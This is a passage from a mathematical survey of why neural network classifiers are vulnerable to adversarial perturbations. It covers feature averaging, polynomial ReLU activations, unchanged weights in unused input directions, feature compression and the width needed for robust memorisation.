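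This proof follows training step by step, so it applies after finitely many steps, whereas the KKT theorems describe only the limit. But it requires small initial weights, while the KKT theorems allow any initial weights, provided that the network eventually classifies the training set correctly.

Li and colleagues also show that more detailed labels prevent the averaging. A network that learns to predict which cluster an input belongs to must distinguish the clusters within each class. Combining its cluster predictions into the two original classes gives a classifier robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible order. They report averaged features and a benefit from finer labels in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. This method requires someone to identify and label the clusters, but it does not require adversarial training.

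### Polynomial activations

Min and Vidal proposed changing the activation instead of the labels. They replace the output of each hidden neuron with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}},$$

which they call a polynomial ReLU. For $p = 1$ it is the ordinary ReLU. For larger $p$ and inputs of length 1, it is the ReLU's output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w_j$ and $x$, so a neuron responds much more weakly to inputs that are not close to its own direction.

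The power $p$ affects what a neuron learns early in training, when its weights are still tiny and mainly their direction changes. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight. Each positive centre on which the neuron is active pulls it with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Suppose the cosines are 0.6 for one centre and 0.3 for another. With $p = 1$, both centres pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With $p = 2$, the pulls are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the cosines, so the mix of the two centres in the neuron's direction does not change. With $p = 3$, the closer centre pulls four times as strongly as the other, and the neuron turns towards that centre alone.

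When each neuron aligns with a single centre, the network computes a sum of terms $(\mu_j\cdot x)^p$, with the ReLU applied to each dot product first. An attacker can still spread a perturbation of length $r$ evenly over the $h$ centres of the opposite class. Each of them then has a dot product of $r/\sqrt{h}$ with the perturbation, and their combined response is

$$h\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt h}\right)^p = r^p\,h^{1-p/2}.$$

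For $h = 50$ and $r = 0.3$, this is 2.1 with $p = 1$, which outweighs the correct neuron's response of about 1. It falls to 0.09 with $p = 2$ and 0.004 with $p = 3$. Min and Vidal prove that for $p \ge 2$ this network withstands perturbations of up to nearly 0.71 at typical inputs if the noise is small enough.

In 2024, Min and Vidal could only partly prove that training finds this network. Using the exact cluster centres as training data, they showed that early in training the average direction attracts nearby neurons when $p = 1$ and repels them when $p \ge 3$. They also trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The dominant neurons learned the two class averages with $p = 1$ and all ten centres with $p = 3$. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow on a two-layer polynomial ReLU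 network finds an optimally robust classifier without adversarial training examples, if the data are Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1.

The evidence from real images is less clear. In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal trained networks of 500 neurons to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, which makes each digit a natural cluster. Larger $p$ made the networks more robust to small changes in every pixel and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, and robustness also improved when the task was to recognise the digits themselves, for which the theory does not predict a benefit. The activation therefore seems to help for some additional reason, and Min and Vidal suggest that it keeps the hidden neurons' responses to different images more varied.

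### Slow convergence to the robust limit

Even when the limit of training is robust, gradient descent may take very long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study this in the smallest possible case. The inputs are single numbers, and the training data are $-1$ with label $-1$ and $+1$ with label $+1$. The network is

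$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2).$$

The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient flow with the exponential loss converges to this boundary from any starting weights at which the loss is below $0.5$. Gradient descent with a small fixed step size also converges to it, but for almost all such starting weights, the boundary's distance to the nearer point after $t$ steps is still less than 1 by an amount of order $1/\ln t$.

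After some time, each neuron is active at only one of the two training points. The boundary is then at

$$x^\star = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never exactly zero. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, because the updates shrink exponentially as the outputs grow. Of 10,000 simulated runs with random starting weights, 2,368 learned to classify both points, and in about a tenth of these the numerator approached a value of at least 1. Such a run would need more than $10^{40}$ steps to move the boundary to within 0.01 of the optimum.

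Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. It is too slow to reach the exact optimum, but the shortfall can be modest. For example, with $w_1 = 2.85$, $w_2 = -0.25$, constant terms that start at zero and a step size of 0.05, training moves the boundary from 0 to about 0.21 within the first thousand steps. The boundary then returns to about 0.10 after a million steps and to 0.05 after $10^{12}$. After a million steps the network has about 90% of the best possible robustness, and gaining the remaining 10% would take impractically many steps.

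Because convergence is slow, ordinary training may never approach the limit that the negative results of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe. A network could in principle be more robust before reaching that limit. However, Li and colleagues show that the vulnerable averages already appear after finitely many steps when the clusters have orthogonal centres and the starting weights are small.

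### When small norm and robustness conflict

The outputs of ReLU and polynomial ReLU networks scale with their weights in the same way, so a preference for small weights cannot by itself explain why ReLU networks learn averages and polynomial ReLU networks do not. Comparing weight norms suggests why the activation matters.

Suppose a class has $r$ clusters whose centres are orthogonal and have length 1, and the network must output 1 at each centre. With one neuron per centre, the smallest total squared norm is $2r$. A single neuron along the average direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{r}$ with each centre, so its smallest squared norm is $2r^{p/2}$.

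| Power p | One shared neuron, r = 25 | 25 separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 250 | 50 |

Sharing a neuron lowers the norm when $p$ is below 2 and raises it when $p$ is above 2. This comparison covers only two candidate networks without constant terms, and training does not necessarily find the smallest norm. The result still agrees with the findings of Li and colleagues and of Min and Vidal for $p = 1$ and $p = 3$.

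Small norm and robustness therefore conflict for ReLU networks when each class consists of many well-separated groups in nearly orthogonal directions. With a single group per class, a shared neuron and a separate one are the same, so the conflict disappears. If groups with opposite labels lie close together, no classifier can be robust, however it is trained. It is uncertain whether photographs have enough nearly orthogonal groups for the conflict to matter, and the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer.

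## Data confined to few directions of the input space

In the limit that the KKT conditions describe, every hidden weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component perpendicular to all of them. Training in practice stops long before this limit, and the weights keep their random initial components in every direction perpendicular to all the inputs. A network trained on data that occupy only a few directions of a high-dimensional space can therefore stay almost as sensitive as an untrained one.

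Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for data in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to $P$. Their theorems hold for any number of examples and any arrangement of them within $P$.

### Weights that training never changes

The network starts as the usual random two-layer ReLU network, written here as $f(x) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$ with fixed output weights $u_i = \pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Gradient descent, in its full or stochastic form, trains the hidden weights on the logistic loss. For one example $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is

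$$-\frac{y\,u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(w_i\cdot x)}{1+e^{y f(x)}}\; x .$$

The fraction is a scalar, so every update to $w_i$ is a linear combination of training inputs and lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

This part doesn't influence training either, because $\hat w_i\cdot x = 0$ for every input in $P$. After training, the $\hat w_i$ are therefore still independent Gaussian vectors, unrelated to what the network has learned. The same reasoning applies if the output weights also change or the network has more layers, since the gradient for a first-layer neuron is still a multiple of the input. The argument fails for Adam, which rescales each coordinate of an update separately and can push the update out of $P$. It can also fail for convolutional networks, where the updates to a filter are combinations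 of image patches, which may span the whole patch space even when the images lie in a small subspace.

At an input $x$ in $P$ with $k$ active neurons, the gradient's component perpendicular to $P$ is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over those neurons. Its length is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{m\,d}},$$

and Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times this value with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. For data with 32 dimensions in a space of 784 and half of the neurons active, the length is about 0.69, nearly as much as the 0.71 of an untrained network's whole gradient.

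If the gradient stayed constant along the path, an attacker could flip the sign by moving about $1.4\,|f(x)|$ away from the subspace. This distance grows during training because the outputs keep growing while the gradient perpendicular to the subspace cannot grow. To show that the distance stays small, Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the smallest output on a training example reaches about $\log^2 d$. At $d = 784$ that is 44, which is more than the length of a typical input with coordinates of size 1, so the estimate is useful only in much higher dimensions.

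### From a large gradient to a changed label

To prove that the sign really flips, Melamed and colleagues do not follow the gradient, because an inactive neuron might switch on along the way and work against the attack. For an input with a positive output, they use

$$z = -\alpha\sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\hat w_i ,$$

which includes the inactive neurons too. Apart from the random weights, this direction is the same for every input in $P$. It is the universal direction that Bubeck and colleagues found in random networks, restricted to the unused dimensions.

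The perturbation $z$ changes the pre-activation of neuron $i$ through two terms. The neuron's own weights contribute a term of size $\alpha\|\hat w_i\|^2$, about $\alpha\ell/d$, whose sign always lowers the output. Their overlap with the other neurons' weights contributes a random term of size about $\alpha\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. When $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the first term dominates for every neuron. Neurons with positive output weights then cannot become more active, and the pre-activation of each neuron with a negative output weight rises by at least $\alpha\ell/(4d)$.

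Let $k'$ be the number of active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to $f(x)$. Together they lower the output by at least $k'\alpha\ell/(4d\sqrt m)$. Choosing $\alpha$ so that this equals $2f(x)$ brings the output to $-f(x)$ or lower, and the perturbation's length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|f(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}.$$

The proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. Even if the data span only one dimension, this condition allows at most eight neurons at $d = 3{,}072$ and about 200 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation. For wide networks, they prove only that the gradient is large.

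### Where a smaller norm helps

If the hidden weights start with standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the same calculation replaces $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ in the last formula with $1/(\beta\sqrt\ell)$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the perturbation for the same output. This happens because training brings the weight components within $P$ back to the size that the labels require, while the perpendicular components stay small. Shrinking all the weights of a trained ReLU network would not have this effect, because it would not move the decision boundary.

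Melamed and colleagues express this benefit as an upper bound on the gradient at $x$, which does not by itself guarantee a safe distance. A short calculation provides one. Let $\hat W$ be the matrix with rows $\hat w_i$. A perturbation $z$ perpendicular to $P$ changes the output by at most $\|\hat W\|\,\|z\|$, and the operator norm of $\hat W$ is about $\beta(\sqrt m+\sqrt\ell)$. The sign therefore cannot change within a distance of about

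$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\beta(\sqrt m+\sqrt\ell)}$$

in those directions. For $m = 1{,}000$, $\ell = 752$ and the usual $\beta = 1/28$, this is about $0.5\,|f(x)|$. With starting weights a tenth as large, it is about $5\,|f(x)|$.

Weight decay, a penalty of $\frac\lambda2$ times the sum of the squared weights, has a similar effect more slowly. With step size $\eta$, every training step multiplies $\hat w_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and no gradient from the data counteracts this. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, values from one of the paper's experiments, it would take about 37,000 steps at $d = 784$ to shrink these components by a factor of 40, the reduction required for the paper's bound to put the gradient below $1/\sqrt d$. A preference for small weights can bring the boundary closer to the data within the data directions, but in the perpendicular directions it only removes weight components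 that don't affect the network's output on the data.

The experiments begin with cases small enough to plot, such as seven points on a line in the plane. A network with standard initial weights learned a boundary that passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much farther from the points. The same happened in a five-layer network with all layers trained.

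In a larger test, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, both in a 784-dimensional space. They attacked 200 points in each case. Starting with smaller first-layer weights made the networks more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace and to unrestricted perturbations, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. The perpendicular directions were evidently the easiest to attack.

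Real images only approximately satisfy the theorem's assumption. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. The inputs still vary a little in the remaining directions, so the weights there change slowly rather than staying fixed. In linear regression, gradient descent learns each direction at a rate proportional to the variance along it. On CIFAR-10, it would on average learn the 2,856 weakest directions about 500 times more slowly than the 98 strongest. The data may also lie on a curved surface that has few dimensions at any point but spans the whole space, a case that Melamed and colleagues leave open.

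### Classifiers that use only part of each input

A network can also be fragile when the data fill every direction. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with the most robust possible classifier for the same data. It argues that networks classify inputs using a small part of the information that separates the classes, which it calls feature compression. An earlier version, *Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks* (Gao, Mudumbai and colleagues, 2024), contains the simplest example.

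Suppose $d$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d \in \mathbb{R}^d$ have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and each has its own class. Any two inputs are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training input withstands perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39 at $d = 3{,}072$. Now suppose a network with linear activations gives class $i$ a score of exactly 1 at $x_i$ and 0 at every other training input. If $X$ is the matrix with columns $x_i$ and $W$ is the product of the network's weight matrices, then $WX$ is the identity matrix, so $W$ must be $X^{-1}$, whatever the number of layers.

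Row $i$ of $W$ must be perpendicular to the other $d-1$ inputs, which leaves a single direction. The component of $x_i$ along that direction is a standard Gaussian number, typically about 1 in size, although $x_i$ has length $\sqrt d$. The score for class $i$ depends on nothing else, so a step of about this size reduces it to zero. To find a perturbation that also raises another class's score to 1, Gao and colleagues write $X = QR$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and $R$ is upper triangular, with the target class and the true class in the last two columns. The perturbation has length

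$$\sqrt{(R_{d-1,d-1}-R_{d-1,d})^2+R_{d,d}^2},$$

and its root mean square is 2 in every dimension. The network therefore has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the best possible robustness.

The exact scores cause this fragility. The linear rule $f_i(x) = x_i\cdot x$ classifies the same inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of size about $\sqrt{d/2}$, as large as the best classifier can withstand. Its scores at the training inputs are about $d$ for the right class and of order $\sqrt d$ for the others. Correct classification requires only that the right class have the highest score, and the usual classification losses do not require exact values.

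In a second theorem, the data are all $2^d$ points $Az$, where $A$ is a random Gaussian matrix, $z$ has entries $\pm1$, and the last entry of $z$ is the label. A linear network that outputs the label exactly must have the last row of $A^{-1}$ as its weights. A perturbation of bounded length then flips the predicted label, although the two classes are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart.

For $d = 12$, Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks on all 4,096 points with the cross-entropy loss. Twenty of them classified every point correctly, and 18 of those had learned nearly the predicted direction. These 18 averaged 36% of the best possible robustness, compared with a predicted 33%. For a random $A$ the prediction averages about 24%, so the less fragile cases were probably overrepresented among the successful runs. ReLU networks could in principle do better, but at $d = 17$ attacks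 on them succeeded with only about 15% of the perturbation that the best classifier would withstand.

### Nonlinear networks and photographs

The theorem for nonlinear networks concerns two points close to an input $x$, one slightly towards the nearest example of class 1 and the other slightly towards the nearest example of class 2. It assumes that the scores are nearly linear around $x$. An attacker can then give the first point the scores of the second by moving it only along the projection of their difference onto the two score gradients. Gao and colleagues conclude that this shortens the move by a factor of $\sqrt d$ by modelling both gradients and the difference between the nearest examples as independent Gaussian vectors. They therefore assume that training has not aligned the gradients with the difference between the classes, which an explanation of trained networks would have to show.

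A further argument, for longer distances, compares an attacker's path with the straight line from an input to the nearest example of the other class. Let $g$ be the difference between the two class scores, and let $\theta$ be the angle between its gradient and the line. Along the line, $g$ changes at a rate of $\|\nabla g\|\cos\theta$, while an attacker who follows the gradient changes it at the full rate $\|\nabla g\|$. If the gradients have similar lengths on both paths, the attacker can produce the same change in $g$ over a distance of about the line's length times the average cosine.

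Gao and colleagues tested this on Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet classifier, by pairing each of four pictures of English springers with the closest picture of an Afghan hound. The attacks that changed the classification from springer to hound were about 5.8 long, or 6% to 7% of half the distance between the paired pictures. (Two of the four ratios in the paper are higher, but they do not match the lengths it reports.) The predicted ratios ranged from 3.5% to 8.1%, and two of them were about half to two thirds of the measured values.

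The average cosines were about 0.001 to 0.003, and a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.002 at the network's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels. If the gradients were all the same length, cosines this small would imply far shorter attacks than the ones found. The predictions come close only because they include the measured gradient lengths, and the gradients must be much longer between the pictures than at the springer. Half the distance to the nearest picture is also a doubtful standard for the best classifier, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise dogs.

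On MNIST, the same comparison used five images of the digit 7 and copies with part of the stroke removed, which the network classified as 1. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of half the distance, whereas $1/\sqrt d$ is 3.6%.

### The claim of a root cause

The abstract of the 2026 paper claims only that a network's robustness "can be" $1/\sqrt d$ of the optimum, which the linear examples prove, but its title claims much more. A more careful two-page version by the same group is titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

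When the gradients have similar lengths, a small average cosine and a short attack describe the same geometry, so the cosine argument does not separate cause from effect. Random linear functions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ because their weights are unrelated to the data. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, a classifier that averages $k$ orthogonal cluster centres has a cosine of $\sqrt{2/k}$ with the difference between two centres of opposite classes, because training favours shared neurons. Both cases count as feature compression, but their causes and remedies differ.

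Stevinson (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, makes the weaker claim that vulnerability can be a by-product of compressing many features into overlapping directions, as one explanation among others. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study compression in yet another sense, how much a network's structure allows it to be made smaller. They show that this compressibility can create a few highly sensitive directions in the network's internal representation.

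### Unused and discarded directions

Melamed and colleagues study directions that training ignored because the training data does not vary along them, whereas in the cases Gao and colleagues describe, the network discards directions that would help to separate the classes. A linear model can have either weakness. One example is a single weight matrix trained on $n$ Gaussian inputs with $n$ classes, using gradient descent on the squared error until the scores are exactly 1 and 0.

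With $n = d$, the inputs span the whole space, so the starting weights don't affect the final fit, which is fragile. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the inputs leave 2,072 directions unused. If the weights start at zero, training finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, and making two given classes tie takes a step of about $\sqrt{(d-n)/2} \approx 32$, close to the 39 that the best classifier withstands. If the weights start at their usual random size, the model fits the same labels, but the weights keep their random components in the unused directions, so a step of about 0.9 is enough.

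Projecting each input onto the span of the training data before classifying it would remove this second weakness. Smaller starting weights would also remove it. Neither helps when $n = d$, because there are no unused directions. The model then has to give up the exact scores and use more of each input, as the rule $f_i(x) = x_i\cdot x$ does.

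## How much width protects every training point

If a network's first hidden layer has fewer neurons than the input has coordinates, the network discards some input directions no matter how it is trained. Several recent papers study how large a network must be for robust memorisation, which means labelling every training input correctly and keeping each label constant within a given distance of that input.

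### Separation and the robustness ratio

Let $\delta$ be the separation of a data set, the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. Suppose the network must output the right label everywhere within a distance $r$ of each training input. The robustness ratio

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{\delta}$$

is this radius as a share of half the separation. No network can reach $\rho = 1$. If $r$ were larger than $\delta/2$, the midpoint between the two closest inputs with different labels would need both labels. At $r = \delta/2$ the two balls touch, and a ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump from one label to the other there. Since $\delta$ is a minimum over all pairs, a single pair of nearly identical images with different labels reduces the largest possible radius for the whole data set.

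Ordinary memorisation, the case $\rho = 0$, takes few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that about $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough for any $n$ mildly separated inputs, and that this is the minimum up to logarithmic factors. For $n = 60{,}000$, $\sqrt n$ is about 245. Each parameter then needs about 245 bits on average, because 60,000 random binary labels contain 60,000 bits of information. The networks are very deep but only 12 neurons wide.

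### Directions that a narrow layer loses

Let $W$ be the first layer's weight matrix, with $m < d$ rows. Then $Wv = 0$ for some nonzero vectors $v$, and two inputs that differ by such a vector get the same output, however many layers follow.

Moving two training inputs by up to $r$ each can change their difference by up to $2r$. The network therefore fails if the difference between two inputs with different labels lies within $2r$ of a vector that $W$ maps to zero. The distance to the nearest such vector is the length of the difference's projection onto the span of the $m$ weight vectors, so inputs with different labels must stay at least $2r$ apart after this projection.

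Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give an example in which projecting separated points onto a few directions brings some of them close together. The data are the $d$ inputs that have a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, all with the same label, and the zero vector with a different label. The separation is 1. If we project the $d$ unit vectors onto any $m$ directions, the squared lengths of the projections add up to $m$, so at least one projection has length at most $\sqrt{m/d}$. With $d = 784$ and $m = 10$, that is 0.11. Moving this input and the zero vector by 0.056 each is then enough to make their outputs equal in a network that depends only on those 10 directions, although a wide enough network could withstand perturbations of nearly 0.5.

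Robust memorisation of these data therefore requires $\rho \le \sqrt{m/d}$, so the first layer needs at least $\rho^2 d$ neurons. With $n < d+1$ examples, a similar data set requires at least $\rho^2(n-1)$ first-layer neurons.

A limit on the change to each coordinate is more demanding. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) also measures the separation by the largest coordinate difference, which is again 1 for these data. Take a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ and scale it so that its largest entry is 1, in coordinate $s$. Lower coordinate $s$ of the $s$-th unit vector by $1/4$ and raise that of the zero vector by $1/4$, so the inputs differ by $1/2$ there. In every other coordinate, changing each input by at most $1/4$ can make the difference equal to half the entry of $v$. The inputs then differ by $v/2$, and the network gives them the same output because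 $Wv = 0$.

Any ratio above $1/2$ therefore requires at least $d$ neurons. Yu and colleagues used changes of $1/3$ in their proof, and Kim and colleagues later established the threshold of $1/2$. The table gives the smallest first-layer width consistent with these arguments for $d = 784$ and at least 785 examples.

| Robustness ratio | Limit on Euclidean length | Limit on each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
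| 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 283 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 636 | 784 |

When the perturbation limit applies to each coordinate, a width below $d$ can fail at smaller ratios too, but the known examples require far more data. Yu and colleagues surround one input with so many inputs of another class that the cubes around them fill a closed shell. Any line through the central input passes through the shell, including a line along which the network's output stays constant. The number of inputs needed to fill the shell grows exponentially with the dimension, and is already about 22 billion for $\rho = 0.2$ in ten dimensions.

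### Logarithmic width for a small radius

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study how the radius depends on the number of examples when the width is below $d$. For Euclidean perturbations, they prove that a network of width $m$, with $7 \le m \le d+5$, can robustly memorise any data set if

$$\rho \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt e}\,\sqrt{\frac{m-6}{d}}\;n^{-2/(m-6)}.$$

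Conversely, if $m < d$ and

$$\rho > 4832\;n^{-2/m},$$

there is a data set that no network of width $m$ can robustly memorise, at any depth.

The sufficient condition comes from a random projection onto $m$ directions, which typically shrinks a vector to $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. The probability that the projected length is less than $t$ times this typical value is at most $(\sqrt e\,t)^m$. Since $n$ inputs form about $n^2$ pairs, we can expect no pair's distance to shrink this much if $t$ is of order $n^{-2/m}$. For $n = 60{,}000$, this factor is $1/60{,}000$ with two directions, 0.11 with ten and 0.80 with 100. Once the width is several times $\log n$, the number of examples has little effect on this factor.

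For the opposite bound, Egosi and colleagues place one class on a sphere in $m+1$ dimensions and the other on a larger sphere around it. They space the outer inputs about one inner radius apart and pack the inner inputs more densely to fill the gaps between the directions the outer inputs provide. A first layer with $m$ neurons does not respond to movement along at least one line through the centre. The roughly $n^2/4$ differences between inputs of opposite classes point in so many directions that one of them lies within $r$ of that line.

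A first layer that preserves distances between the training inputs, as the standard Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees, can still leave the network vulnerable to small perturbations. Egosi and colleagues give an example with two inputs, the zero vector and the first unit vector. A linear map whose first output is $x_1 - x_2/r$ keeps them at distance 1. But moving the zero vector by $-r$ in the second coordinate gives it the same image as the other input, because the map stretches that direction by a factor of $1/r$, which is large when $r$ is small. An orthogonal projection avoids this problem because it never stretches any vector.

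At $d = 784$ and $n = 60{,}000$, the sufficient condition guarantees a ratio of about 0.009 for a width of 28 and about 0.1 for a width of 406. The impossibility result has such a large constant that it excludes only widths 1 and 2 at this sample size. It still implies that networks of constant width, such as those with $\sqrt n$ parameters, cannot protect a fixed radius as $n$ grows, but for width 12 the bound applies only above about $10^{22}$ examples.

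The title's claim that logarithmic width suffices therefore holds only for a radius that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt d$, though the radius need not shrink as $n$ grows. Egosi and colleagues left open whether the radius must depend on the dimension. The example with unit vectors largely answers this, because it limits the ratio to $\sqrt{m/d}$ with only $d+1$ inputs.

Egosi and colleagues still measure the separation in Euclidean distance when another norm limits the attacker's change. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $r$, the whole change can have Euclidean length $r\sqrt d$, so the radius in the sufficient condition is smaller by another factor of $\sqrt d$, and the impossibility result is unchanged. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the sufficient condition is the same as in the Euclidean case, but the radius in the impossibility result is larger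 by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

### Networks for every feasible radius

Slightly more than $d$ neurons per layer are enough for any ratio below 1. Egosi and colleagues prove this for width $d+6$ in the Euclidean case, with a depth of order $nd\log\frac{d}{1-\rho}$.

An earlier construction by Yu and colleagues for limits on each coordinate is easier to follow. It has width $3d+1$ and processes one training input in every two layers. For training input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the network first computes how far each coordinate of the input $x$ lies outside the permitted range around $x_i$, and then

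$$E_i(x) = y_i - \frac{y_i}{\delta - 2r}\,\bigl(\text{sum of these excesses}\bigr).$$

The labels are positive whole numbers. Inside the cube around $x_i$ there is no excess, so $E_i(x) = y_i$. Inside the cube of an input with a different label, at least one coordinate exceeds the range by $\delta - 2r$ or more, so $E_i(x) \le 0$. The network keeps a running maximum of these values, and its final value is the correct label in every cube. The remaining neurons carry the input $x$ forward from layer to layer.

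For $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, this network has about 120,000 layers and 565 million nonzero weights. As $r$ approaches $\delta/2$, the factor $1/(\delta-2r)$ grows without limit.

Networks with one hidden layer can also robustly memorise any data set, but they may need more than $n$ neurons, whereas an ordinary fit needs at most $n$. Yu and colleagues prove this with equally spaced inputs on a line and labels that mostly alternate between 2 and 4. For $\rho = 0.8$, when the label changes between two neighbouring protected intervals, the output must be much steeper somewhere between them than it is on average within them. Each such change requires two kinks, and a ReLU neuron provides only one.

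### Counting parameters

Kim and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the number of parameters for Euclidean perturbations. Their count includes weights that are zero. If an architecture with $p$ parameters can robustly memorise every data set of size $n$ with ratio $\rho$, then

$$p \ge c\left[(\rho^2\min(n,d)+1)\,d + \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\right)\sqrt n\right].$$

The first term follows from the width bound, because each neuron in the first layer has $d$ incoming weights.

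The second term comes from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with $p$ parameters, it is at most of order $p^2$, so even ordinary memorisation takes about $\sqrt n$ parameters. Robust memorisation requires fitting labels on more than $n$ points. Suppose $k$ unit vectors along different axes each have a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and let $c$ be the vector whose coordinates on these axes are the labels. Every unit vector labelled $+1$ is at a distance of $\sqrt{k-1}$ from $c$, and every one labelled $-1$ is at the same distance from $-c$. The points $c$ and $-c$ are $2\sqrt k$ apart. A network that robustly memorises $c$ with label $+1$ and $-c$ with label $-1$, with a ratio slightly above $\sqrt{1-1/k}$, therefore also labels all $k$ unit vectors correctly.

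With $n/2$ such pairs placed far apart, the architecture can label $nk/2$ points in every possible way, where $k$ is about $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.99$, each pair sets the labels of about 50 points, and this term is about seven times as large as it is for an ordinary fit.

The upper bounds fall into three ranges. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and an additional $d$ parameters for the input connections.

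| Robustness ratio | Range at n = 60,000 and d = 784 | Sufficient parameters | Labels within each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1/(5n√d) | Up to 0.00000012 | √n | All correct |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.007 | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | Correct except on an arbitrarily small share |
| Above 1/(5√d) | Above 0.007 | n d² ρ⁴ | All correct |

In the lowest range, robust fitting needs no larger a network than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors, but the protected radius is only about a ten-millionth of half the separation.

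The construction for this range projects the inputs onto about $\log n$ directions and divides the projected space into a grid of cubes. It numbers the cubes and uses the network of Vardi and colleagues to assign a label to each number. A continuous network cannot jump from one number to the next, so it makes errors in thin strips along the cube boundaries. If the balls are small enough, shifting the grid can keep all $n$ away from these strips. A random shift puts a given ball across a boundary with probability about $\rho\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, so avoiding this for all $n$ balls requires $\rho$ to be about $1/(n\sqrt d)$.

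For larger balls, Kim and colleagues divide the inputs into groups of about $1/(\rho\sqrt d)$ inputs each and shift the grid separately for each group. There are about $n\rho\sqrt d$ groups, and the number of parameters each requires is the square root of its size, for a total of the $n d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ in the table. Balls from other groups may cross the strips, which causes the small share of wrong labels.

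Kim and colleagues measure this share for a uniformly random point in the ball, so their result for this range guarantees robustness to random perturbations but does not rule out adversarial examples. Adding neurons with a threshold activation, whose output can jump, removes the errors.

When $\rho$ is above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, the projection needs about $\rho^2 d$ directions to keep the balls apart, up to logarithms. The network's layers have about this width and about $\rho^4d^2$ weights each, and the number of layers grows in proportion to $n$. When $n > d$, the width matches the lower bound up to logarithms, but the parameter count does not. For $\rho = 0.5$, $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, the lower bound is about 154,000 parameters and the upper bound about 2.3 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kim and colleagues state in the abstract of the published version that the bounds agree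 up to logarithms for every ratio when $d$ is comparable to $n$ or larger.

### Why the law of robustness still holds

With far fewer than $nd$ parameters, a network can keep labels constant around every training input, whereas the law of robustness implies that such a network has a large Lipschitz constant when it fits noisy labels. These results are compatible because robust memorisation does not limit how steep the function is between the balls. Suppose the outputs are exactly $+1$ and $-1$ in two balls whose centres are $\delta$ apart. The gap between them has width $(1-\rho)\delta$, so

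$$L \ge \frac{2}{(1-\rho)\,\delta}.$$

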